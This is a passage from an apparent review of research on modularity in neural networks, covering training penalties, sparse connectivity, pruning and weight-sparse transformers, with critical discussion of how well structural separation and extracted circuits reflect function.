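Bhandari and colleagues looked for much broader functions, such as planning, reading and empathy. Their nodes are the weight matrices of three related models, Llama-2, its chat version and Vicuna, with seven matrices in each layer. They asked ChatGPT which of 53 skills each question in 174 multiple-choice datasets required. Then they pruned each model separately for each dataset and recorded how much of each matrix remained. They combined these results to estimate how important each matrix is for each skill, and gave two matrices a strong edge if they are important for the same skills.

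The matrices formed communities whose mixes of skills differed significantly. This is weak evidence of specialization, because the edges already came from the skills. The researchers also clustered the skills, linking those that relied on the same matrices, and compared the clusters with four categories from cognitive science, including memory and language. The adjusted Rand index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08, no better than chance. The models may group skills differently from the psychologists' categories, or ChatGPT's labels may be too rough to show the grouping.

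Bhandari and colleagues ran a more direct test using fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. They matched datasets to the communities with the most similar skills and trained only the matrices in those communities. The weights changed more than when they trained random sets of matrices, but accuracy was no better. Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy, though it also adjusted far more weights.

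This counts against using the communities as targets for training, but it does not show what they do in the original model, because training can make a matrix contribute to a skill it did not contribute to before. The control was also demanding, because the random sets replaced the community's matrices with others of the same kind from one or two layers away, which may have similar functions. The experiment provides no evidence of sharp boundaries between communities, but it could easily miss a rough division of skills between early and late layers.

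## Training penalties that push a network to separate

The training of most networks described so far did not favour separation. Researchers can change this by adding to the loss a penalty that grows as groups of units become more entangled. A good structural score is then expected, because the network was trained to separate. It is more informative to ask how much the penalty reduces performance and whether the separated groups do different jobs.

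Penalties also differ in whether the groups of units form during training or are chosen by the researchers in advance. If the researchers chose the groups, an algorithm that later recovers them has only detected the structure the researchers imposed.

### Lowering the eigenvalues

Filan and colleagues based their penalty on the Cheeger inequalities, which link low eigenvalues to good divisions. They added the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian to the loss, each with a weight of 0.1. An eigenvalue usually changes smoothly with the network's weights, so gradient descent can lower it.

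In the six-unit network, strengthening an edge between the two chains by a small amount raises the second eigenvalue by 3/32 of that amount, while strengthening an edge inside a chain lowers it by 1/32 of that amount. To reduce the penalty, training therefore weakens the edges between the chains and strengthens those within them. Nobody has to specify the chains, because the eigenvector determines which edges count as crossing. The eigenvector changes with the weights, so the boundary can move during training.

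Computing eigenvalues was slow, largely because of a coding problem the researchers noticed only when the paper was ready to publish. They therefore tested the penalty on a small MLP with three hidden layers of 64 units, using MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. The table gives averages over ten networks, each divided into 12 groups.

| Penalty | Pruning | n-cut | n-cut, shuffled | Networks better than all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
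|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 0.957 |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 0.934 |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 0.959 |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 0.896 |

In pruned networks, the penalty reduced the share of edge strength leaving an average group from 59 to 46 percent. It also raised the error rate from 6.6 to 10.4 percent, an increase of more than half, though Filan and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small.

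Without pruning, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, but the networks divided worse than their own shuffled copies. Their n-cut was 1.1 lower than that of unpenalized networks, while the n-cut of the shuffled copies was 1.9 lower. The penalty had evidently produced a mix of strong and weak weights that is easy to divide in almost any arrangement. The trained arrangement may have divided worse than a random one because the penalty targeted divisions into two, three and four groups, while the n-cut was measured with 12. Filan and colleagues measured only clusterability and accuracy in these networks, so it is unknown whether the groups had different functions.

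### Starting from random groups

Another method takes less compute and changes only the starting weights. Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags. They multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which keeps the average size of the weights the same. At the start of training, about 46 percent of the connection strength between two hidden layers is then between neurons with the same tag, compared with 10 percent without the scaling. Training then proceeds as usual, with no penalty.

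In MLPs, this worked better than the eigenvalue penalty. After pruning, networks trained on MNIST had an average n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 for ordinary networks and 9.20 for their own shuffles. On Fashion-MNIST the n-cut was 6.27, compared with 8.69 for ordinary networks. Every network had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles, with or without pruning, and accuracy was within about 0.1 percentage points of the ordinary networks'.

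The boundaries between groups here are set before training, although training can erase them. The random tags contain no information about digits or clothing, so the low scores may only show that 40 epochs of training and pruning did not remove the initial pattern. The groups could still come to do different jobs during training, but Filan and colleagues did not test for this.

Filan and colleagues report that neither method made convolutional networks clusterable, and they give detailed results for the initialization. In small networks trained on MNIST, it lowered the n-cut after pruning only from 10.46 to 10.15, while the shuffled copies scored 10.00. None of the ten VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, half of them pruned, divided better than its shuffles. The researchers used a weaker version of the initialization for these architectures, multiplying weights by 0.8 and 2.8, which may explain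 part of the failure.

### Penalizing connections between fixed groups

The inside-weight fraction *C* was not far above chance in Golechha and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. To train for a higher *C*, they subtracted a multiple of it from the loss for each chosen weight matrix. Training can raise *C* by shrinking the weights between groups or enlarging the weights within them.

Calculating *C* requires a partition, so the groups must be chosen before the penalty can be applied. Golechha and colleagues tried choosing them by clustering the gradients. This gave a slightly better start, but the advantage disappeared during training. In the end they cut each layer into four equal blocks, in the order its units happened to be listed. In a layer of 64 units, the first 16 form one group, the next 16 another, and so on.

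Such an arbitrary boundary should do little harm in a network trained from scratch, because the units of an untrained layer are interchangeable and training can build a given function from any of them. In a pretrained language model, the units already have learned functions, and the boundary may separate units that contribute to the same one. The groups in a transformer's MLP input matrix also include coordinates of the residual stream, which have no obvious individual meaning.

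The penalty separates the chosen matrices almost completely, even in pretrained models. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-70m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text for two epochs, with these results:

| Groups | Chance level of *C* | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

Separation need not change how a network solves its task. A one-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 perfectly while every component became fully separable. Its representations of the numbers had much the same frequency pattern as those in earlier models trained without a penalty, which suggests that it used the same algorithm.

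### Separate groups without extra specialization

Golechha and colleagues tested whether the groups had different functions by running each network with only one group switched on, and then with only that group switched off. The first test shows whether a group is sufficient to recognize a class of images, and the second whether it is necessary.

In the penalized CIFAR-10 classifier, one group was sufficient and necessary for recognizing trucks. Another could recognize ships by itself and also helped with airplanes and birds, which the researchers suggest may be because all three have a pointed front. When the researchers divided an ordinary classifier into equally arbitrary groups, those groups also specialized in particular classes. The penalty had therefore made the groups more separate, but not noticeably more specialized.

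The results for a language model were different but supported the penalty no better. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-1B on chemistry questions and checked whether groups specialized in particular categories of question. The groups hardly specialized with or without the penalty, and the penalized model performed worse.

The GPT-2 results are hard to use because the paper interprets them in opposite ways. According to the main text, only one or two of the four groups in the penalized model can usually predict the next token alone, while three or four often can in the ordinary model. According to an appendix, the same result shows that three groups often suffice in the penalized model, while the ordinary model has more cases where no single group does.

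Separating a group within one matrix also does not isolate it from the rest of the model. In the language models, the penalty applied to the MLP matrices, and attention heads could still move information between the groups. Golechha and colleagues suggest that their groups may be at the wrong level of detail, and that specialization may exist at a level they did not test. The experiments count against the idea that dividing neurons into groups automatically makes each group specialize, but they do not rule out other kinds of specialization.

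### Smaller circuits

The penalty did shrink the circuits that recognize each class of image, which could help researchers. Golechha and colleagues isolated each circuit by repeatedly removing connections that did not contribute to recognizing its class, then counted the remaining parameters. In CIFAR-10 classifiers, the circuits had about 38 percent fewer parameters on average with the penalty than without it. Results on MNIST were similar. Repeated pruning takes a lot of computation, so the researchers did not try it on language models.

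Golechha and colleagues argue that the circuits did not shrink simply because the penalty had removed many weights, since only 1,024 of the classifier's 271,424 parameters (0.4 percent) connect different groups. That count looks too low, because dividing a 64-by-64 layer into four equal groups leaves 3,072 weights between them. But 3,072 weights are still only about 1 percent of the network, so their argument holds.

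A small change can have a large effect because about 97 percent of the parameters are in the layer that feeds the first 64 fully connected units. If recognizing trucks needs only 16 of those units, pruning can discard all the weights into the other 48. Separation in the next layer makes this easier, because the discarded units no longer feed the ones that remain. This would explain the smaller circuits, though the researchers did not test it directly.

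Golechha and colleagues also argue that separation leaves less room for superposition, because four spaces of 16 dimensions have far fewer nearly perpendicular directions in total than one space of 64. However, this depends on each feature staying inside one group, which separated weights do not ensure. For example, the identity matrix is perfectly separated, yet it passes on every direction unchanged, including directions that mix all four groups.

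An earlier version of the paper by Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues was titled *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*. They later changed the title and the abstract, which now reports that the separated models show no more task specialization but do form smaller circuits. In the conclusion, they acknowledge that the modules did not bring the expected benefits for interpretability. The newer wording fits the results better, because a smaller circuit gives a researcher less to read but does not make its function any clearer.

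### Charging connections for their length

Clune and colleagues had penalized the length of connections in evolved networks, but the neurons of an ordinary MLP have no positions, so their connections have no length. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training, which places neurons in space and penalizes a weight more heavily the farther apart its two neurons are. Neurons that work together can then keep strong connections with little penalty by being close to each other.

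Gradient descent changes weights but not positions, so a strong connection between two units that start far apart would incur a large penalty. The method therefore also swaps neurons within a layer during training. If two neurons swap positions and keep their weights, the network computes the same function, but its connections may become shorter. Searching for good swaps takes a lot of computation, so the method does it only at intervals.

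In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle extended this approach to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Their agents moved around small grids. In two tasks, set in two or three dimensions, they had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. In another, they had to reach the correct one of two keys. The networks that chose the moves had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

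The researchers used a logarithmic penalty, roughly log(1 + length × |weight|), which favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. For connections of length 1, two weights of size 1 add a total of 1.39 to the penalty, while a single weight of size 2 adds 1.10. They phased in the penalty early in training, pruned the weakest weights and neurons, and then trained the network further without the penalty.

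As the penalty grew stronger, the networks split into groups that each handled movement along one axis. For example, the goal's horizontal position connected mainly to the actions "left" and "right". With strong penalties, the groups in the obstacle tasks became completely independent. In the key task, both groups still used the input that identifies the correct key, since neither could navigate without it. Removing either the distance term or the swaps made the networks less modular.

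The researchers found these groups with a modified Louvain algorithm rather than specifying them. The algorithm first leaves out the inputs and later assigns each one to the group it connects to most strongly. It then merges neighbouring groups if this makes them better isolated or more similar to groups based on correlated activity. Because activity helps determine the final boundaries, agreement between structure and function is partly built into the method.

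The test of function, which disabled a group by setting all its parameters to −50, was more independent. In one three-dimensional network, disabling a group reduced forward and backward moves by 83 percent. In a network for the key task, it reduced up and down moves by 95 percent. With a weaker penalty, disabling each of the two groups reduced moves along its own axis, by 91 percent for one group and 42 percent for the other.

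Part of this effect may be trivial, because disabling a group that includes the output units for "up" and "down" stops those moves whatever its hidden units do. The results from the obstacle tasks are more informative, because the proportion of moves ending in failure did not rise. The agent could no longer move properly along one axis but still made sensible decisions along the others, as one would expect from separate modules.

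Separation reduced the agents' success rate by 11.4 and 12.5 percent in the obstacle tasks and by 0.8 percent in the key task. Training took 17 percent longer on average, though the resulting networks had about 90 percent fewer parameters. These tasks were unusually well suited to separation, since movement along each axis has its own inputs and actions. In an agent trained to play the video game Pong, the same penalty produced only one module.

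Newer work shows that a distance penalty does not always produce modules, and that modules do not always improve performance. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. They used the measured positions of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and compared eleven versions on three decision tasks.

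Some versions reached a *Q* of 0.4 to 0.5, compared with about 0.1 for versions with few biological constraints. But one of the best performers, with accuracies of 88 to 99 percent, did not become strongly modular. One of the most modular versions did poorly on two tasks. The researchers interpret a high *Q* as a sign of distinct functional subnetworks, but a score computed from the weights cannot establish that the subnetworks have different functions.

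### Noise that grows with activity

Noise can have a similar effect without giving units positions. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete used the earlier task in which a network learns four independent functions of separate inputs. They added noise to each hidden unit, with variance proportional to |*h*|^α, where *h* is the unit's activation. The network separates only if the noise grows with activity, as it does when α is 1 or 2. When α is 0, the noise has constant size.

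Mixing can increase error when units are noisy. Suppose one output should equal *x*₁. The network could carry *x*₁ in a single unit, or it could carry *x*₁ + *x*₂ in one unit and *x*₂ in another, then subtract. Both methods are exact without noise. But if the noise has a standard deviation of 10 percent of each unit's activity, with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 10, the first method has a typical error of 0.1 and the second has one of about 1.5, because the noise in two large numbers does not cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

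For a network with one hidden layer, the average extra squared error is:

σ² × Σ (outgoing weight)² × |*h*|^α

σ sets the strength of the noise, and the sum covers every outgoing weight of every hidden unit. Training can minimize this quantity directly instead of adding noise, and minimizing a version summed over layers also separated deeper networks. When α is 0, the formula no longer depends on activity and becomes an ordinary L2 penalty. A network can mix several signals by rotating them and reverse the rotation in the next layer without increasing that penalty, so constant noise does not discourage mixing.

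The units' activation function also affects separation. Linear networks did not separate even when the noise grew with activity. Networks with units whose output levels off at high inputs separated less than those with a variant of the ReLU. A penalty on activity alone also led to separate groups, but it left some units permanently silent. Including the outgoing weights in the penalty avoids this, because a unit with weak outgoing connections incurs almost no penalty and can become active again.

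Dropout also adds noise that grows with activity, since switching off a highly active unit changes more than switching off a quiet one. In this task, a dropout rate of 5 percent was enough to make the connections modular. This may help explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' image classifiers more clusterable, although their dropout rate was much higher and their tasks did not split cleanly. Near-duplicate units could also explain their result.

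The researchers did not tell the network which units to group or how many groups to form. They also changed the task so that two of the four signals had to mix, either before the functions or after them. Under the penalty, the network mixed the signals in the first layer when mixing came before the functions and in the last layer when it came after. It kept four separate groups elsewhere, so the groups followed the structure of the task. When a group connects only one input to one output, its role is also clear from the wiring, without removal tests.

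This approach has two main drawbacks. Stronger noise increases separation but eventually makes the network less accurate. The training data needed for the groups to appear also grows exponentially with the number of independent inputs. If a task with one input needs *m* examples, the researchers estimate that one with *D* inputs needs on the order of *D* × *m*^*D*. With *m* = 10, that means 40,000 examples for four inputs and 800 million for eight. The penalty doesn't prevent the network from learning functions that mix the inputs, so the data have to rule those functions out.

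Building the right boundaries into a network can reduce the data it needs. In one experiment, researchers trained a network with separate blocks for its two inputs on a bell-shaped function, using examples from two opposite quarters of a disk. The network usually predicted the other two quarters correctly, while a fully connected network of the same size did not. But in 2 or 3 of 20 runs, the separated network fitted the training examples and got the rest of the disk wrong.

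### Reducing what two halves share

A penalty can also act on the units' activity and so change the connections indirectly. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) divided the units of a recurrent network into two fixed halves and penalized the mutual information between them. Mutual information measures how much knowing the state of one half reduces uncertainty about the state of the other.

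The information shared by the network's two halves is hard to calculate for many units at once, so the researchers trained a second network to estimate it. The second network learns to distinguish true pairs of states, taken from both halves at the same moment, from mismatched pairs. The more reliably it distinguishes them, the more information the halves share. The two networks train in turn, so that the second improves its estimate and the original learns its task while lowering that estimate.

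In one task, a network of 40 units had to store two independent bits. Brief pulses switched each bit on or off. All 20 networks trained with the penalty succeeded, as did all 20 trained without it. With the penalty, activity in each half of the network usually followed one bit. The modularity score *Q* of the correlations between units averaged 0.30 with the penalty and about −0.02 without it.

The connections separated much less. Their *Q* averaged 0.11, so about 39 percent of the connection strength still crossed between the halves, compared with 50 percent in an unstructured network. *Q* stayed below 0.1 in 10 of the 20 runs. Tomoda and colleagues describe one of these runs, in which one half handled both bits while the other lost most of its connections and produced mainly noise. The two halves share little information when one of them carries almost none, so a network can satisfy this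 penalty without dividing the work.

In the runs where both kinds of separation appeared, the correlations separated before the connections did. Tomoda and colleagues suggest that functional specialization probably drives structural change. But their penalty acts directly on activity, so one would expect activity to change first. A penalty on connections might change the order.

The penalty had little effect on the connections without an additional L2 penalty on the weights. In a second task, the network had to recover two chaotic signals from their sum. With both penalties, *Q* averaged 0.375 for the correlations and 0.088 for the connections. Without the L2 penalty, *Q* was 0.380 for the correlations but only 0.013 for the connections, so the activity of the two halves was as distinct as before even though the weights barely separated them.

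## Networks limited to few connections

Training penalties discourage some connections, but a network can still keep them. A stricter approach fixes the number of connections in advance, either between chosen groups or throughout the network. Fixing the number between two groups gives an unusually clean test of whether structural separation produces functional specialization, because researchers can set the separation exactly and then see what each group learns to do.

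### Two modules with a limited number of links

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two modules of 100 neurons each. Each module is fully connected internally, but only a fraction *p* of the possible links between the modules exist. Each module sees its own handwritten digit for five time steps. The network must name one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. The modules could divide this work almost perfectly if each recognized its own digit and passed on a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

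The number of links stays fixed during training, but their positions can change. When a link's strength reaches zero, the algorithm removes it and adds a new one at random.

The modularity score *Q* of this network follows directly from *p*. A module of *n* neurons has *n*² internal connections, and *pn*² links run in each direction between the modules. The total is 2*n*² + 2*pn*², so a share of 1/(1 + *p*) lies inside the modules. Because the modules are equally large, the share expected by chance is one half. This gives:

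*Q* = 1/(1 + *p*) − 1/2 = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*))

| Fraction of possible links, *p* | Links in each direction | Share of connections between modules | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.18 | 1,800 | 15% | 0.35 |
| 0.11 | 1,100 | 10% | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1% | 0.49 |

With two equal groups, *Q* can be at most 0.5. The formula counts every connection equally, so *Q* does not depend on the trained weights. A few connections with large weights could therefore matter more than *Q* indicates.

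Béna and Goodman used three measures of how much more closely each module was tied to its own digit than to the other. For the first, they passed the module's output through a bottleneck of five neurons. After training, they froze everything except the connections from the bottleneck to the output, and retrained those to identify one digit or the other. The bottleneck is necessary because a readout from all 100 neurons can learn to recognize digits even if the module's own weights are random.

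The second measure uses weight masks, much like those of Csordás and colleagues. It finds the 5 percent of the network's weights that best recognize one digit and counts how many lie in each module. The third compares a module's activity on pairs of inputs that share one digit but differ in the other. In a specialized module, activity should stay similar when only the other module's digit changes.

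The retraining and correlation measures of specialization began to rise only once *Q* exceeded about 0.49. The mask measure rose from the start, but only slightly until *Q* reached about 0.4. At a *Q* of 0.35, the modules could have almost no specialization, even though only 15 percent of the connections ran between them.

For the final version, published in 2025, Béna and Goodman shrank the modules to 25 neurons and changed how they measured specialization. They trained a separate network to read each digit from one module's activity. They also trained a readout on both modules together, then switched one module off to see which digit the readout could no longer identify. They kept a version of the correlation measure. Specialization was again weak even at a *Q* above 0.4 and rose sharply close to the maximum.

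The threshold may be so high partly because most of these measures detect which information is present in a module, not where the network computed it. Suppose module A recognizes a 7 and passes the result to module B. A readout can then find the 7 in B, so B looks unspecialized although it did none of the recognition. The mask measure depends more on which weights perform the computation, which might explain why it rose earlier. Keeping information inside a module was one of Fodor's properties, and the experiments still show that a high *Q* does not ensure it.

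### What else specialization depends on

*Q* also doesn't account for module size, so two networks with the same *Q* can have different numbers of links between modules. A *Q* of 0.49 leaves 100 links in each direction between modules of 100 neurons, but only about 6 between modules of 25. In Béna and Goodman's final experiments, the number of links was the main influence on specialization when each module received only its own digit.

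When both modules received both digits as input, module size had the largest effect on whether they specialized. They began to specialize when they were too small for one module to recognize both digits alone. A network with spare neurons does not need to divide the work, so both modules may learn both tasks.

Specialization also depends on the data. When the two digits were often the same, the modules did not specialize, because recognizing one digit gives a good guess at the other. Specialization was stronger when the inputs were letters and each module received letters from a different set.

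Specialization also depended on how the network produced its answer. A shared output layer led to more specialization than a design in which each module gave its own answer and the network used the more confident one. In the second design, one module often made all the decisions, so it needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman point out that one module deciding while the other supplies context is also a division of labour, although their measures don't detect it.

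Specialization could change while the network processed a single input, and one score per module averages over these changes. With many links and unchanging images, specialization fell as soon as the modules started to communicate and then stayed level. With noisy images it kept falling, because each step brought new information worth passing on. When the digits appeared at different times, both modules first specialized in whichever digit was already visible.

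These networks are tiny, and Béna and Goodman chose the boundary between their two modules. They acknowledge that their measures would miss a specialized group spread across both modules. But the task was close to ideal for splitting work between modules, so the weak link they found between structure and function suggests that structure may also be a poor guide to function in less clear-cut cases.

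### Pruning until the structure of the task appears

A hard limit on connections can also reveal boundaries between modules that nobody imposed on the network. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) trained MLPs on tasks with a known structure, then pruned the networks to see whether the remaining connections matched that structure. Most of the tasks were Boolean functions, which combine true-or-false inputs using AND, OR and NOT. The researchers looked for sub-functions with separate inputs and sub-functions whose results are reused in several later steps.

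The researchers first checked whether ordinary training was enough to make networks modular. In one task, two of the four outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and the other two outputs only on the last two inputs. For each input and output, the researchers multiplied the absolute weights along every path between them and added up the products. The paths between related inputs and outputs were significantly stronger than the others in networks with one hidden layer, but not in networks with two or three, although every network solved the task perfectly. Presumably, the signals along the unrelated paths cancelled out or were too weak to change the answer, but absolute weights cannot show this.

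Their pruning method has no preset sparsity target, so the task determines how sparse the network becomes. The method trains the network, removes the smallest weights and retrains, repeating this as long as accuracy matches the original network's. When accuracy falls short, it returns to the last successful version and removes fewer weights at a time, until it cannot remove even one without falling short again.

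Pruning weights revealed the separate inputs but not all of the reuse. In a second task, the ideal network computes three intermediate results from the inputs, combines them into two, and uses each of those for eight outputs. After pruning, most networks had the expected two heavily used units in the second hidden layer, but more than the expected three in the first. Patil and colleagues suspect that early pruning removes some connections from every unit, leaving none with enough to compute a result that needs many inputs. To solve this, they first pruned whole units, starting with those whose removal should change the loss least, and then pruned weights.

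To find modules in the pruned network, they grouped the units in each layer by which later units each could reach. They then merged two groups in neighbouring layers if most connections leaving the earlier group went to the later one and most connections entering the later group came from the earlier one.

This usually recovered the known structure of the Boolean functions, provided the network had more layers than the function had steps. It worked better when more outputs reused a sub-function and worse when sub-functions shared inputs. The number of layers also affected which modules were found. In one function, two separate sub-functions fed a third, whose output two more used. All of these parts appeared as separate modules in networks with at least five layers of computation, but the later parts appeared as a single module in shallower networks. The modules therefore depend on how a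 particular network computes the function as well as on the function itself.

In an image task, the networks had to classify two digits, with ten outputs for each. In 33 of 36 trials, pruning left two completely separate modules. Their functions are clear from the wiring, because a module that connects one image to its ten outputs can only classify that image. Training Filan and colleagues' networks to add two side-by-side digits did not lower their n-cut, but that task requires combining information about both digits before the output, and pruning stopped at a fixed 90 percent.

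Patil and colleagues also tried a task that required combining information from two digits. Networks received images of two digits from 0 to 7 and computed three Boolean functions of their binary forms. The method usually found a module for each output, and in deeper networks it also found the two groups of units that processed the images. But the units in the middle layers rarely separated and often formed one group, even though the networks were 98 percent accurate.

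The method works well on clean tasks, but its repeated retraining would take a lot of compute for a large network. Its results also depend on its settings. To merge two groups, the researchers required 90 percent of the connections to match for the Boolean functions but 60 percent for the digits. For a task of unknown structure, nobody could check which setting gives the right modules.

### Language models with almost every weight at zero

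Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models with a limit on the number of nonzero weights. After each update, the algorithm keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts by allowing all the weights and gradually lowers the limit, usually over the first half of training. Weights set to zero still receive updates and can become nonzero again if an update makes them large enough. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

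The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations in most places. One part, a table that predicts the next token from the current token alone, stays dense so the sparse weights don't have to memorize common pairs of tokens.

The limit is meant to discourage superposition, because spreading a feature over many neurons requires many connections and these models have few. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, describes the aim as a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

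Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they learned a mask over the model's nodes, which include its neurons, the channels of its attention heads, and each point where a component reads from or writes to a coordinate of the residual stream. They replaced the activation of every excluded node with its average over the training data and looked for the smallest circuit that achieved a loss of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 percent for the right token.

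The circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. If the circuits have similar numbers of nodes, this comparison exaggerates how much less there is to understand. In a dense network, 20 neurons that feed 20 others have 400 edges between them. If only one weight in 16 remains, the same 40 neurons have 25 edges.

The clearest circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another distinguishes the two kinds. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

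Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text, and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. If this description is right, the average should fall too low in a very long nested list, and the model should close one bracket instead of two. The unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction about the unpruned model on new inputs is stronger evidence for the description than the circuit's small size.

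Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits were sufficient and necessary. Each circuit is sufficient by construction, because it performs its task when all the other nodes are replaced with averages. When they replaced only the circuit's nodes, performance on the task collapsed. OpenAI describes this as deleting the circuit's few edges, but removing a node also cuts all its connections to the rest of the model, so the test removes more than the circuit. The test also does not show whether the model could still perform the other 19 tasks, as it would need to for a double dissociation.

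Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Milder limits may reduce accuracy less. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports that small models with 75 percent of their weights at zero still did well on a narrow family of tasks, though accuracy fell when the training data covered a wider range.

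Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon. The researchers call these results preliminary.

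### Doubts about the circuits

In February 2026, a researcher repeated the experiments on models trained on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, this time measured by the number of nodes. But several tests suggested that the circuits don't always reflect what the complete model does.

One test used a nonsense task. The model normally continues a sentence about a boy or a girl with "he" or "she", but the researcher searched for a circuit that would produce "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the search must have created the circuit by choosing which nodes to remove. Lepori and colleagues tested the same objection with random networks.

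Other circuits performed a real task in the wrong way. In one circuit, an attention head that focused on the name in the sentence in the complete model instead spread its attention evenly over all the words. The circuit worked only because its remaining nodes responded almost exclusively to names. Some nodes also responded to different things in the circuit than in the complete model.

Another test used sentences with two people, in which the model had to choose the pronoun for the first person. The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by reading the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. The complete model was also right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have relied on that shortcut. But many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that always failed on these sentences.

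These experiments replaced excluded nodes with zeros, while Gao and colleagues used averages. The researcher switched to zeros because they gave smaller circuits, and later acknowledged that averages might have given more faithful ones. The results show that a small circuit with a low loss can be misleading, but because of this difference, they don't show that the published circuits for Python code are wrong. The researcher thinks the search method is flawed, but not necessarily the sparse training.

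Gao and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but they already addressed part of the criticism in their original paper. They report there that the circuits fail a stricter test of faithfulness, in which excluded nodes take values drawn from other inputs instead of their averages. They defend using averages on the grounds that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help. The nonsense task counts against this argument, because a search can find the rare combinations that help. The conference abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still describes the validation as having "considerable rigor", a description that fits the correct prediction about long lists better than it fits the circuit sizes.

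Part of the problem comes from layer normalization. Removing most of the nodes shrinks the residual stream, so the normalization amplifies whatever remains, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) prevents this by never dividing by less than the complete model would on the same input. Zhang also looks for circuits that reproduce the model's decisions, including its mistakes, because a search for correct answers favors circuits that are more accurate than the model. Another proposal is to remove many different subsets of the excluded nodes, so that a circuit cannot depend on one combination that happens to work.

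### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, switched off one weight at a time, leaving the rest of the model intact, and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

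The researchers tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, which had to recover at least 75 percent of the lost performance. Restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than 25 percent, and the rule could apply to at most half of the text. The researchers then repeated the test on ten new samples of text and counted only the rules that passed reliably.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
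|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same design, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison, since they differ mainly in sparsity. The abstract's range of 12 to 31 percent for sparse models does not match the figures in the paper's table. The percentages also depend on which language model writes the rules. Changing it moved them by up to about 30 points on a less strict version of the test, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

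The gap suggests that sparse training makes weights easier to explain even without a search for circuits. Most nonzero weights still had no reliable rule, though some may have a role that the rules cannot express. The rules rarely covered more than two or three neighbouring tokens, and they describe when a weight matters but not what it computes.

Finding a rule for each weight does not show that the weights form groups. In one neuron that responds to numbers, each of the nine input weights had its own rule, and several of these rules were for numbers with one, two or three digits. One way to look for larger functional parts would be to group weights with similar rules and remove each group.

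### A sparse network need not be modular

A network can be modular without being sparse. With no links between its modules, Béna and Goodman's network would have a perfect *Q* of 0.5, but each module would still have 10,000 internal connections, far too many to read.

A network could also have a small circuit for every behaviour without dividing well into a few large groups. Suppose each of 1,000 neurons connects to four others at random, and one behaviour depends on a chain of five neurons. The circuit has only four edges. But if each neuron's connections are counted separately, the five neurons have 20 in total, and 12 of those lead out of the chain. Circuits can also share neurons, which the groups of a partition cannot.

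The circuits that Gao and colleagues found resemble such chains more than isolated modules. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues think a researcher could find the quotation-mark circuit from the weights alone, but they doubt this would work for the bracket circuit.

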